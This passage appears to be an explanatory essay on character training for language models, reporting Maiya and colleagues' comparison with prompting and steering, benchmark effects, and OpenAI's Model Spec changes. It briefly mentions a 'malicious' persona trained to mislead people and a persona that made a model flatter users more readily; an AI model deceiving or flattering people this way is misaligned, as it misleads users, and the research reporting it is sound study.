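Maiya and colleagues compared character training with two other methods: a system prompt, and activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity while it writes. They trained a classifier to recognise the 11 personas, then gave the models 500 requests with added instructions to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves.

Prompted models often went back to sounding like an ordinary helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did badly in Qwen. On average, models with character training stayed recognisable most often.

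This is good evidence that training changed the default, but a default that survives such instructions is not always an advantage. The helpful assistant is arguably a prompted model's "real self", so the model is following the instruction when it drops the persona. Training replaces that default with the new persona. A shop that wants its assistant to keep one voice would want the persona to persist, but a user tired of sarcasm might not. The added instructions asked for authenticity rather than a different tone, so the experiment does not show how easily a user could turn the sarcasm off.

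In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual voice, and the trained model wrote the second after the user said, "Tell me more". The first two rows of the table give the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect) on that second reply. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than the alternative, with 50% meaning no difference.

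| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in second reply, DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona in second reply, full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| More coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The SFT stage clearly helped the models keep the persona after a reply in another voice, which matters for drift. But the group tested this over only two replies, not over twenty or a hundred turns.

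Steering sometimes produced a caricature. When asked about vaccines, the Llama model steered to be sarcastic wrote long strings of capitals and hyphenated insults, while the trained version was sarcastic in ordinary sentences. For Gemma, the advantage of training over prompting was small enough to be chance (the standard error was 6.2 points). Maiya and colleagues noticed that Gemma played prompted personas with less exaggeration, so a good prompt may be enough for some models.

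### Effects on other abilities

Maiya's group also ran five standard tests on three of the personas and concluded that character training does not reduce ability. The exception was the malicious persona, which lowered Llama's score on school science questions from 59.2% to 41.9%, but its constitution included instructions to mislead people.

The results for Qwen fit that conclusion less well. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, its score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with the flourishing persona and 47.4% with the loving one. These drops are far larger than the standard errors of about 1.2 points. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, its score rose from 59.5% to about 70% with either persona, a gain that is hard to explain by a kinder tone.

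The scoring method may explain part of both changes. The software compared the probabilities of fixed answers, the kind of scoring that Hua's group had found unreliable. The drop on TruthfulQA is still a reason to test a model's honesty again after changing its character, though it is not clear evidence that Qwen became less truthful.

None of the five tests measured instruction following with checkable constraints, where Ji's prompted roles did the most damage, so it is still unknown whether a trained persona avoids that damage. All the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and no human raters checked the judgements about traits and coherence.

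### What developers publish about character

Large developers train character too, but as Maiya and colleagues note, they have not disclosed their full methods. Anthropic uses a form of Constitutional AI to encourage traits "like curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness" in its Claude models. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a public document on how they should behave.

OpenAI (2025) described in detail how the assistant should sound in the October 2025 version of the Spec. By default, it should sound "like a colleague, rather than a close personal friend". It should answer a plain "Hello" with a polite offer of help and "yooooooooo" with an equally casual reply.

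Many rules came with examples of good and bad answers. For a question about how apps agree on encryption keys, OpenAI rejected both an accurate but dry explanation and one that describes an "intricate mathematical dance". Such examples show how much enthusiasm is too much, which is hard to convey with an adjective like "curious".

The rules also had different levels of authority. Warmth and professionalism were guidelines, which a user could override just by writing in a different tone. Curiosity was one level higher, so only an explicit instruction could override it.

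OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) mentions that instruction following and personality often need different training techniques and fail in different ways. This is consistent with treating character as a separate step, although OpenAI did not describe the techniques.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. Objectivity remains a firmer default. A user can ask for a one-sided argument, but the model should not offer one based only on a guess that the user would like it.

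The general reason for the reorganisation, according to OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions do not cover the situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the new Spec and is testing new ways to teach the values.

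### Detailed rules or general values

OpenAI itself made many of the arguments for detailed rules in March. A specific rule settles a question once, so similar prompts get more similar treatment and users know what to expect. It also gives the public something definite to criticise. If a rule requires polite greetings and the model answers "Yo!", anyone can see the fault, whereas people could argue at length about whether it shows enough care.

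Rules are also useful during training. When dozens of people or several models write or judge the example answers, a shared description of the voice makes them less likely to favor different voices.

Detailed rules go out of date. An earlier rule required models to show their work before answering hard problems that needed calculation, but OpenAI found that newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Rules also cannot cover every occasion. A model that has learned how to greet people and how to explain encryption still has to choose a tone when someone wants help with a eulogy for a difficult father. If it applies the nearest rule too literally, its writing will have the flat uniformity that makes so much chatbot prose easy to recognise.

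General values such as honesty and care hardly determine a voice, since a brisk doctor and a chatty one can both have them. If style also follows each user's preferences, the assistant may sound quite different to two people who ask the same question. That is reasonable for a product with many kinds of users, but it makes the assistant's style less consistent than a fixed voice would. It also makes drift harder to detect, because a change of tone might be the adaptation OpenAI wants.

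Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects to the retirement of sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. He argues that these were never matters of style, and he would have given them more authority. He also contrasts the Spec, which he still regards as a set of rules for action, with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more weight on character and virtue.

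He has a point about curiosity, which OpenAI had ranked above warmth and professionalism a year earlier. A curious assistant may ask a question that changes the answer, and one that cares about people may mention a risk the user had overlooked. The results from Maiya's group also suggest that character is more than tone. The flourishing and loving personas are both kind, but the model flattered people more readily with one than the other. But removing a section does not necessarily remove the trait from the model, and OpenAI may expect the new value of care to encourage some of the same behavior.

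More developers now face this choice. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies around the world have begun to publish model specs with little independent guidance on how to write them.

Open Character Training gives limited support to the view that a short document is enough, since training on about ten statements produced a voice that a classifier could recognise. But those statements describe manner quite directly (gentle teasing, for example), so they are closer to style rules than to a value such as care. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on a page of broad values and another on a long list of style rules, then measure how much each copy's style varies within and between registers.
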